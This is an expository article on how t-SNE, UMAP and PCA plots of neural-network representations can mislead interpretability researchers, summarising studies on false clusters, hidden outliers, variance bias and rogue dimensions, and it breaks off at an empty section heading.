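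By the theorem, for any data set with a positive score, there are others whose scores are as close to zero as one likes, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts for them as for the original. Even a layout with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a standard collection of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE pictures of the original and the impostor were practically indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker. UMAP placed the clusters differently in its two pictures, but both looked equally well clustered.

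Many people run PCA on their data before t-SNE, and PCA breaks the exact cancellation. In a test on 1,000 points from two clusters, data sets whose clusters differed greatly in strength still gave similar t-SNE pictures after PCA.

Whether the impostor's clusters are false depends on what the reader wants to learn from the plot. The impostor's distances are in the same order as the original's, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. If the added distance is only noise, ignoring it is useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But the plot misleads a reader who takes the white space between clusters as a sign that the groups differ greatly. A t-SNE plot of a language model's representations could show two languages as separate clusters whether language accounts for nearly all of the distance between sentences or hardly any of it.

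When all points are nearly the same distance apart, tiny differences in those distances determine the whole picture. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures depending on the changes. They also proved that any layout t-SNE can converge to could come from data arbitrarily close to equidistant.

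Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE shows separate clusters if the data contain round, sufficiently well-separated ones. They also cite a 2021 study by Yang and others, who collected well-clustered real data sets that t-SNE failed to show as clustered even with reasonable settings. None of those data sets had the separation that the proofs require.

### Missing clusters and missing outliers

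One extra point can make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average position of the others, both clusters vanished. The same happened with 5,000 points. The extra point hardly changed the PCA plot.

The extra point distorts the picture so much because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is nearly empty. If each of the 2000 coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cluster are about $\sqrt{4000}\approx 63$ apart, while each is only about $\sqrt{2000}\approx 45$ from the cluster's centre. As long as the clusters aren't too far apart, a point at the overall average is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes up much of their neighbour probability, so t-SNE pulls them all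 towards it. A researcher who adds the average representation to the data as a landmark could cause this by accident.

The effect also appeared in representations from a language model. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points made by averaging halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE picture, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but several added points could still change its clusters considerably.

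The outliers did no harm because t-SNE draws them close to the other points. To measure how far out a point lies, Bergam and colleagues divide the width of the empty gap around it by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They proved that this number can't exceed about 3.27 in a t-SNE picture of a large data set, however extreme the outlier is in the original space. An outlier's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 like any other point's, so it always has a minimum total attraction to the others. If it were very far away in the picture, its similarity to them there would be too low to match those probabilities, and the forces would pull it back.

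In practice, t-SNE rarely showed an outlier with a value above 0.2. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. Most of the fraudulent records stood apart in the PCA plot, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest. UMAP also suppresses outliers, but tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE leaves them near the edge. Neither plot is therefore reliable for finding unusual inputs to a network.

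### Jumps in the map

Points that belong between two clusters also tend to end up inside one of them. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain why. t-SNE has no formula that assigns a position to a new input, so they defined one. They keep all existing points of a finished picture fixed, add one new input $x$, and place it at the position $y$ with the lowest mismatch $L$:

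$$f(x)=\arg\min_{y} L(y;x)$$

This is a good approximation only if a new point hardly moves the old ones. On four data sets of 5,000 points, adding or removing a point shifted the layout by about 3 to 4% of its size.

With this map, one can change an input gradually and watch its position in the picture move. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping clusters and moved a new point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position in the picture jumped from one cluster to the other. Near the midpoint, the mismatch has two low points, one in each cluster, and a tiny change in the input can switch which is lower. Inputs from the overlap therefore land in one cluster or the other, and the picture shows a clean gap between clusters that overlap in the data. Liu and colleagues call this an *overconfidence-inducing discontinuity*.

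They call the other kind of jump *fracture-inducing*. If the perplexity is too low, the mismatch has many small dips, where points get stuck and form small clusters in arbitrary places. This happened at perplexity 5, which is within the 5 to 50 range that van der Maaten and Hinton called typical.

Liu and colleagues provide a score for each kind of jump, and neither score requires labels. The *perturbation score* looks for false gaps. It moves an input $x_i$ a chosen distance $\lambda$ forwards or backwards along each of the first three principal components, and records the largest resulting movement in the picture:

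$$\max_{e\,\in\,\{\pm u_1,\,\pm u_2,\,\pm u_3\}}\|f(x_i+\lambda e)-y_i\|$$

On a "Swiss roll", a smooth sheet rolled up in three dimensions, t-SNE split the sheet in two, and the points with high scores lay exactly along the split.

The *singularity score* helps detect fractures. It measures how flat the mismatch is around a point's position, since a point in a very flat place will move a long way if its input changes slightly. The score is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the mismatch's matrix of second derivatives. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall steeply and then level off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity at or above the value where they level off.

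They also tested ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 collection. They used t-SNE to plot its representations of 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 images of textures, which belong to none of the classes. Ideally, the textures would appear separate from the photographs, but t-SNE placed some of them inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original space, these textures lay between the photographs and the other textures, so their membership in those clusters was much less certain than it looked.

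If we pick one misplaced texture and one genuine photograph at random from the same cluster, the texture has the higher perturbation score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached 70% and 41%. The score is therefore useful as a warning but too unreliable to confirm that any single point is correctly placed. On a laptop, computing the exact score took 35 seconds per point for 5,000 images, and approximations reduced this to about half a second.

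A picture can also draw distant points too close together, an error that researchers discuss less often. The software package in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* flags both this error and the opposite one, neighbours drawn far apart.

### Limits for every method

Better algorithms can reduce these errors, but a flat picture can't represent every pattern of neighbours. Suppose we draw all neighbours less than 1 cm apart and all other pairs at least 1 cm apart. If two neighbours of a point aren't neighbours of each other, the lines from the point to them form an angle of more than 60 degrees, so at most five such lines fit around the point. We therefore can't correctly draw a sentence with six neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another.

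Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, work out how many dimensions a correct drawing needs. They treat the data as a graph, a list of which pairs of points are neighbours, and look for a layout and a distance $r$ such that

- neighbours are less than $r$ apart, and
- all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart.

With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover the list of neighbours from the picture. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap between the two kinds of distance. For almost all graphs, the number of dimensions must grow with the logarithm of the number of points, even if $\alpha$ is well below 1 and distance is defined in an unusual way. With ordinary straight-line distance and $\alpha=1$, the number of dimensions must be at least about a fifteenth of the number of points, which is more than 600 dimensions for 10,000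 points. So any method limited to two or three dimensions must misrepresent some neighbours for almost all large inputs.

"Almost all" here refers to all possible lists of neighbours. Most of these look random, with each pair about as likely to be neighbours as not, whereas representations from a trained network are far more orderly. Snoeck and colleagues get a similar, slightly weaker result when every point has the same small number of neighbours, which is closer to the graphs that t-SNE and UMAP use. They also show that the logarithmic growth usually remains when the data have clear clusters. They leave open what share of the neighbours a flat picture could keep, and which properties of real data would help. Their result concerns individual neighbours, so it doesn't contradict the proofs that t-SNE can show well-separated clusters.

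### Overlaps and regular curves in PCA

PCA has artefacts of its own, although it doesn't tear sheets or create white space between clusters. Groups can overlap in the first two components and separate in a later one, as one group did in the plot of human genotypes. If all the points are about equally far apart, no direction stands out, and the first two components are practically random. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) shows that such a plot can contain meaningless outliers and apparent structure.

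PCA can also turn randomness into smooth curves. A *random walk* is a sequence of positions in which each step goes in a random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to one in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Component $k$ holds a fixed share of the variance, and the position along it after $t$ of $n$ steps follows a cosine wave:

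$$\text{share}_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad \text{position}_k(t)\propto\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, and the first two together account for 76%. Since $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

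Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the first two principal components of a random walk account for most of its variance. Others had seen the same pattern in plots of how a network's weights change during training, so the pattern alone doesn't show that training follows a simple path. In the middle of training, the path of an image network, ResNet-50-v2, closely resembled a random walk, except that more of the variance lay along the first component, as it would if the weights also drifted steadily in one direction.

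The same caution applies to ordered representations, such as the average hidden state at each position in a line of text. Neighbouring averages are similar, as in a random walk, so PCA tends to draw a smooth curve with most of the variance in a few components. Six components held 95% of the variance in the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, compared with 91% for a long random walk. For Llama-3.1-8B, three components held 96.8%, compared with 83% for a random walk. These shares alone are weak evidence that a model has built a special curve. Interventions gave stronger evidence, because changing only the directions of these components changed where the models broke lines.

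Even a random walk produces a circle in a PCA plot if it has to end where it began, because its first two principal components are a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. A ring of months could therefore mean only that each month's representation resembles those of the months before and after it.

### Are such pictures worth making?

Biologists have argued about this more than anyone else. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and usually present the results as a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Chari and Pachter argue that distortions in these plots make them counter-productive even for exploring data.

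They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest in the picture. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells on the two lists combined that appear on only one, was consistently above 0.7, so on average fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. They also found groups of three to eight cells that were all equally close to one another, and other groups that were all equally far apart. UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way, so a reader couldn't tell them apart.

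Chari and Pachter also tested mixing, which people look for in plots of languages or hospitals too. They merged two collections of pancreas cells with each of two correction methods. Both methods mixed the collections to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP pictures the collections looked well mixed after one method and separate after the other. Someone who compared two ways of removing a hospital signature by looking at UMAP plots could choose the wrong one for the same reason.

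Their best-known argument uses Picasso, a program that arranges cells in any shape the user wants, such as an elephant. They found that the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better, and concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are just as arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and clusters on the same three data sets:

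| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types predicted correctly from the ten nearest points in the picture | over 90% | under 62% |
| Original ten nearest neighbours kept | over 15% | under 5% |

All the methods kept fewer than 40% of the original neighbours, but t-SNE and UMAP usually replaced the lost ones with cells of the same type. In the PCA and elephant plots, the cell types overlapped heavily.

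A weakness of this comparison is that the cell types came from clustering algorithms. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same neighbour graph to the clustering algorithm and to UMAP. This sharing partly guarantees that the two will agree. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This is strong evidence against the claim that the elephant is as faithful as the usual plots.

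The two teams also disagree about whether reducing the data to two dimensions loses information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted types from 50 neighbours and did consistently worse in two dimensions than in many. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and did at least as well in the pictures as in the original space. The data sets also differed in part, so both results may be correct.

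Lause and colleagues found that the cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the pictures than in the original space. They attribute this to distances in high dimensions being uninformative, which would mean they aren't worth preserving. The theorem from Bergam and colleagues suggests a more worrying interpretation, that t-SNE would also raise the scores of groups that barely differ. The simulated cells did belong to distinct types, so their separation was real, but an engineer looking at a new model doesn't know in advance whether its groups are distinct.

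Both teams agree that flat pictures distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. Chari and Pachter would replace them with narrower analyses, such as computing directly how well two collections mix, or drawing a tree of the distances between cell types. Lause and colleagues would keep them as a source of hypotheses to check in the original data. They replied only to the elephant argument, not to the result on mixing.

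## Can a picture mislead about what the model uses?

Even an undistorted projection can mislead readers about how a network works. It shows how representations differ, but later layers may use a small difference and not use a large one. The visible pattern may also come from the researcher's choice of inputs.

### Present, readable and used

Suppose a network receives a list of binary digits and has to report whether the sum of four of them is odd. If those four are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3, which is odd. The answer is *present* in the input because the digits determine it. But a linear probe, which only compares a weighted sum of the digits with a threshold, can't reliably *read* the answer from the input, because changing any one of the four digits reverses it. Once the network has learned the task, a linear probe can read the answer from a later layer. The network *uses* the information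 at that layer if changing it there changes the output to match.

A network's representations can contain information that the network doesn't use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran lists of binary digits through an untrained network. They could recover one particular digit from the network's last layer before the output with at least 98% accuracy, although the network had not yet learned to use that digit.

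A system can also use information that a probe can't read. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The numbers determine the result at every step, but nobody without the key can read them. This kind of calculation is too slow for many purposes, which may hint at why trained networks usually store information in simpler ways.

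A successful probe therefore shows only that information can be read from the model's representations. A picture shows even less, because it leaves out most of the directions a probe can use.

### The inputs can create the pattern

People often name an axis of a plot from the points at its ends. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that such names may hold for only one set of inputs. BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. They then picked single coordinates, or neurons, and for each one read the ten sentences in a collection with the highest values.

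For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, a character took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

Two people judged each list without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in the space or a random draw of sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

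BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the far end of almost any direction contains a group of sentences with something in common, but which group depends on the collection. In a UMAP plot, the four collections formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could also tell most of them apart in the original space. Someone who studies only Quora questions therefore sees only one region of BERT's space. The judges also contributed to the illusion, as one found an average of 1.6 patterns per list while another found only 0.56.

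Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. For about 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the trend was the same in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

Nobody seems to have repeated the neuron experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but a related problem affects Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave it questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each with the answers "Yes" and "No". They fitted a direction that separated the hidden states of true answers from those of false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along that direction, the separation is

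$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^{+})-\phi(q,a^{-})\big]$$

where $a^{+}$ is the true answer and $a^{-}$ the false one. If "No" scores 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores trade places, it adds −3.

With no earlier conversation, the direction separated true from false answers cleanly, even for questions left out of the fitting. After a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers on purpose, the margin between true and false answers became negative. The direction may have reflected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

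The researchers therefore fitted a new direction that also worked on opposite day. It remained fairly stable for general questions, but still reversed for questions about the topic of certain conversations. In one, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written this conversation, but replaying the script was enough to cause the reversal. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The reversal also occurred in other models, so a plot of true and false answers made without a conversation may not apply during one.

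### Large variance is not the same as importance

PCA chooses directions by variance, so the most visible pattern in a plot isn't necessarily the most important one. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the two match in small networks, using tasks they had designed. Each input had 32 binary digits. The easy task was to report one digit, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, and its output step computed both answers from the same layer.

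In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. On the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The hard feature, marked with different symbols, made no visible difference to the layout. Someone who saw only this plot might think the network had learned a single simple task.

If a feature has two equally common values whose average representations are a distance $g$ apart, the feature contributes $g^2/4$ to the variance. Ten times the variance therefore means only about 3.2 times the distance. The output step can compensate for a smaller distance with larger weights, so the network can be equally reliable on both tasks.

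The researchers confirmed that the network used both features by changing its representations. When they moved the representations along the difference between the two averages for the easy feature, they could reverse every easy answer without changing a hard one. The same method worked for the hard feature with a smaller move, although an extremely large move also changed easy answers. When they kept only the first two principal components, the network still did the easy task perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance. They had to keep at least four components before the hard answers improved on chance.

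t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. As the researchers added more of them, the hard feature became difficult to see in t-SNE plots too.

Easy features tend to take up more variance than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, although the network identified both perfectly.

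The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In one experiment, image networks called ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Because of the bias, sparse autoencoders may miss a weakly represented feature that the model needs, since their training rewards them for reproducing the parts of a representation with the most variance.

The 2024 experiments included small transformers, and Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. An equally controlled test would be hard to run on a large language model of 2025 or 2026, because nobody has a complete list of the features it computes.

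Researchers can defend a PCA plot by running the model on the leading components alone. If those components were meaningless, the model would do much worse. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a subset of the components recovered most of the original performance. This is good evidence that the model can use those components, but the model may need the others for inputs that weren't tested.

### A simplified model can fail on new inputs

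Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared simplified models with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "([" the next closing bracket has to be "]". The model's second attention step looks for that open bracket by comparing two sets of vectors, called keys and queries. In plots of their leading directions, these vectors were arranged by nesting depth, which suggested that the model matches brackets by depth.

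The researchers then replaced every key and query with its projection onto a few of those directions and ran the model. With four of the 32 dimensions, this simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster caused the same problem.

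On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading directions showed coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but not all the finer differences the model needed.

PCA can cause this failure because it keeps only the directions in which the chosen inputs vary most. If a direction distinguishes depth 11 from depth 12, and no training string goes beyond depth 10, the training strings may barely vary along it. A plot fitted to those strings then leaves the direction out, even if deeper strings are added to the plot later. Fitting the projection to more varied inputs should help, but it may still miss important features with little variance.

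A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues simplified the model by forcing it to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on the deepest strings.

They repeated the test with models that predict the next character in code. The models had learned from Java functions, and the simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest drop came from simplifying an attention head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. With its keys and queries cut from 64 dimensions to 16, the original and simplified models agreed on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code caused no such drop, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues that help to predict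 brackets.

These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. There seems to be no direct replication on a large model from 2025 or 2026. In a related case, the factuality direction in Gemma 3 also worked on the inputs used to find it but reversed in a new context.

### A few coordinates can dominate the distances

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Without the first coordinate, their similarity is 0. Scaling both vectors to length one doesn't reduce the first coordinate's influence, because it is still ten times as large as the next largest.

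Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found similar cases in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure how much each of the 768 coordinates contributes to it. In layer 11 of XLNet, pairs of randomly chosen tokens had an average similarity of 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. They call such coordinates *rogue dimensions*.

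A coordinate that is large but constant has little effect on a PCA plot, because PCA subtracts the average first. But some rogue dimensions also vary a lot. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, similarities based on the other 767 explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original similarities, so that one coordinate had almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike. In the worst case, Euclidean distance also depended almost entirely on one coordinate.

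Setting the rogue dimensions in the last layer to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. In BERT, their effect on similarity matched their effect on predictions more closely. Rogue dimensions responded especially to full stops and the first position in the text, so plots of these models may largely reflect punctuation and position.

A simple remedy is *standardization*, which subtracts each coordinate's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

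$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardization, the models' word similarities agreed better with people's judgements in almost every layer. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle ones. Standardization can therefore change the conclusions drawn from comparing layers.

Standardization gives every coordinate the same variance, which may also be wrong. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Representation biases* that many components of a representation are noise, so ignoring variance altogether would introduce another bias.

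Large language models also have *massive activations*, extreme values that occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four of them among the about 40,000 numbers in LLaMA2-7B's hidden states for a short text. The largest was around 2,000, while the median size was 0.2. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

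Unlike XLNet's rogue dimension, these values are essential to the model. Setting the four to zero cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual averages left it at 69%, so they act as constants. In a plot, they can place the first token far from all the others even though they carry no information about the text's meaning, which supports Ning and colleagues' decision to leave that token out.

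Newer models have massive activations too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them in the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen families, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. OpenAI's GPT-OSS (2025) gives each attention head a built-in way to direct attention away from the real tokens, but according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the model still relies on massive activations at the first token.

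Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how standardization changes the representations of three recent models. He used the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions share the variance:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. Three components with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 98, 1 and 1 give 1.04.

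| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Participation ratio before standardization | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

Without standardization, a PCA plot of these Qwen vectors would show little more than one direction. OLMo had no comparable coordinate, so the problem depends on the model.

Whether extreme values appear also depends on the tokens sampled. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found none in Llama-3-8B, and accounting for the variance in models of that kind took hundreds of components. This seems to conflict with the result for Llama-3.1-8B, but Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama's outlier was absent at the special token just before the answer, so the two studies may have sampled different tokens.

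A dominant coordinate can also have a clear function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer make language models favour frequent tokens. Removing such a coordinate from a plot to reveal other patterns may therefore hide something the model uses.

### What interventions can settle

Interventions can show that a model uses a pattern, as they did for the circles of weekdays and months. They can also show that a model hardly depends on a prominent pattern, as with XLNet's rogue dimension. But researchers can only intervene on something they have already noticed. If they choose their targets from PCA plots, they may never test a feature with little variance.

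A strong intervention can also hide other causes, which Lampinen and colleagues call *causal preemption*. If a model normally combines two clues and a researcher pushes one to an extreme value, that clue may determine the answer by itself. The other clue would then look irrelevant, even though the model uses it on ordinary inputs.

The replacement value also matters. If Sun and colleagues had only set the massive activations to zero, they could have wrongly concluded that these values carry vital information about each text.

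An intervention may affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work on this by Makelov and others. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. The first is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher finds that the diagonal direction (1, 1) separates the two answers, and moves the state (−1, 0) along it until its projection onto that direction matches that of (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Because $q$ is now 1, the output changes, although the model doesn't normally use either coordinate to tell the answers apart.

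A result that is valid in one context may not hold in another. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma 3's hidden state along a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Reblitz-Richardson found two more sources of error while studying how models decide whether to refuse harmful requests. When a model was already almost certain of its decision, the measured effects of an intervention varied erratically between positive and negative, because the outcome had almost no room to move in one direction. Tests at a layer after the model had made its decision could also mislead, since information that mattered earlier may no longer have any effect there. He observed each problem in only one or two of the four models he studied, so it isn't yet clear how common they are.

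## How should a reading of a picture be tested?

Even specialists often use a picture to judge properties of the data that its projection method doesn't preserve. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reviewed 136 papers that used projections in interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appears in 75 of them and UMAP in 31.

They sorted the uses into seven tasks. In their view, t-SNE and UMAP suit three of these: finding a point's neighbours, finding clusters and spotting outliers. PCA and MDS are better for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density and the separation between known classes. Most papers used a suitable method for the first three tasks, but far fewer did for the other four. t-SNE had the most misuses, but UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, above the rate of about half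 for PCA and MDS. The pattern was similar in papers published after the best-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out, in 2016 and 2019.

These counts measure whether the method suited the task, not whether the conclusions were wrong. Nearly all the papers left out settings such as perplexity, so the review couldn't take them into account. The review also counts spotting outliers as a suitable use of t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE hides outliers, so misuse may be more common than the counts suggest.

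In the review, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four didn't understand what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything less familiar, and two had asked ChatGPT for advice. Tuning for separation is particularly harmful if the researcher then presents the separation as a finding.

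Eight experts on projection methods suggested further causes. Five blamed software, since t-SNE and UMAP have polished libraries and the alternatives are harder to run. Jeon and colleagues propose programs that tune the settings automatically and warn about unsuitable ones, but leave the choice of method to the user so people still learn how the methods work. They also want workshops and tutorials, because warnings in papers have had little effect. Until such tools exist, they advise researchers to identify their task, choose a method and quality measure that suit it, tune the settings to that measure, and mark points that are badly placed in the picture. These steps should produce a better picture, but they don't test the conclusions people draw from it.

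### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Statisticians distinguish *exploratory* analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance, from *confirmatory* analysis, which tests a stated claim. De Bodt and colleagues consider two-dimensional pictures exploratory. They compare the pictures to microscopes, which show things people didn't know to look for. For example, their own map of scientific abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers. They think researchers should never base a definitive statement about the data on a picture, and should test whatever it suggests by other means.

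A reading needs testing partly because a picture gives people many chances to find something. Suppose a researcher colours the same layout by 12 unrelated labels, and each has a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, and the researcher will probably publish only that one.

In practice, researchers often mix the two kinds of analysis. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers used projections both to check that the data looked as expected and to generate new hypotheses, and they often misinterpreted the projections.

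### Stating the claim and varying the picture

In an invented example, an engineer tests a network that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras. She uses 2,000 photographs, 400 for each of five species. The network gets 200 wrong: 80 foxes and 30 of each other species. She records a vector of 512 numbers from a middle layer for each photograph and plots the vectors with t-SNE. One corner of the plot contains a cluster of 150 points, 75 of which represent photographs the network got wrong. She looks at the 150 photographs and finds that 135 were taken at night.

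She starts by writing down what the picture suggests, because a vague impression such as "something is wrong in that corner" would fit almost any result. She makes three claims:

- Errors lie close to other errors in the original space.
- The network makes more errors on night photographs than on day photographs.
- The difference between night and day at this layer causes some of those errors.

The second claim can be tested without a picture. Of the 2,000 photographs, 200 were taken at night, 40 for each species. The network gets 90 of the night photographs wrong (45%), compared with 110 of the 1,800 day photographs (6%). She noticed the corner because of its errors, so its error rate of 50% may be too high. She therefore counts every night photograph, including those outside the corner.

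Next she varies the method and settings to see which features of the picture stay the same. She runs t-SNE at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, and UMAP with 15 and 50 neighbours. She repeats each setting three times with different random seeds. She also leaves out a different tenth of the photographs each time, because t-SNE with a PCA start would otherwise give the same picture whatever the seed. The 150 points mostly stay together in all 15 pictures, but they lie in a corner in only six, and at perplexity 10 they split into two clusters. She therefore ignores their position and the split. On the first two principal components, night and day photographs overlap.

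A cluster that passes this test may still be weak, since t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate separation at any setting. The test is more useful for ruling clusters out. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, give an example from a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from hydra, a small freshwater animal. At perplexity 40, one type of nerve cell formed two separate clusters, although gene activity in the two was hardly distinguishable.

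Their method, scDEED, scores each point on how well the picture preserves its surroundings, defined as the nearest half of the data. It then shuffles each gene's values across the cells, which destroys all real neighbourhoods, and recomputes the scores. A point is dubious if its score falls among the worst 5% of the shuffled scores. One of the two nerve-cell clusters consisted of dubious points. Raising the perplexity to 230 merged the clusters and reduced the share of dubious points from 4.77% to 0.51%. But because the score covers half the data, it probably favours settings that preserve the broad layout over those that preserve the nearest neighbours.

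### Measuring the claim in the original space

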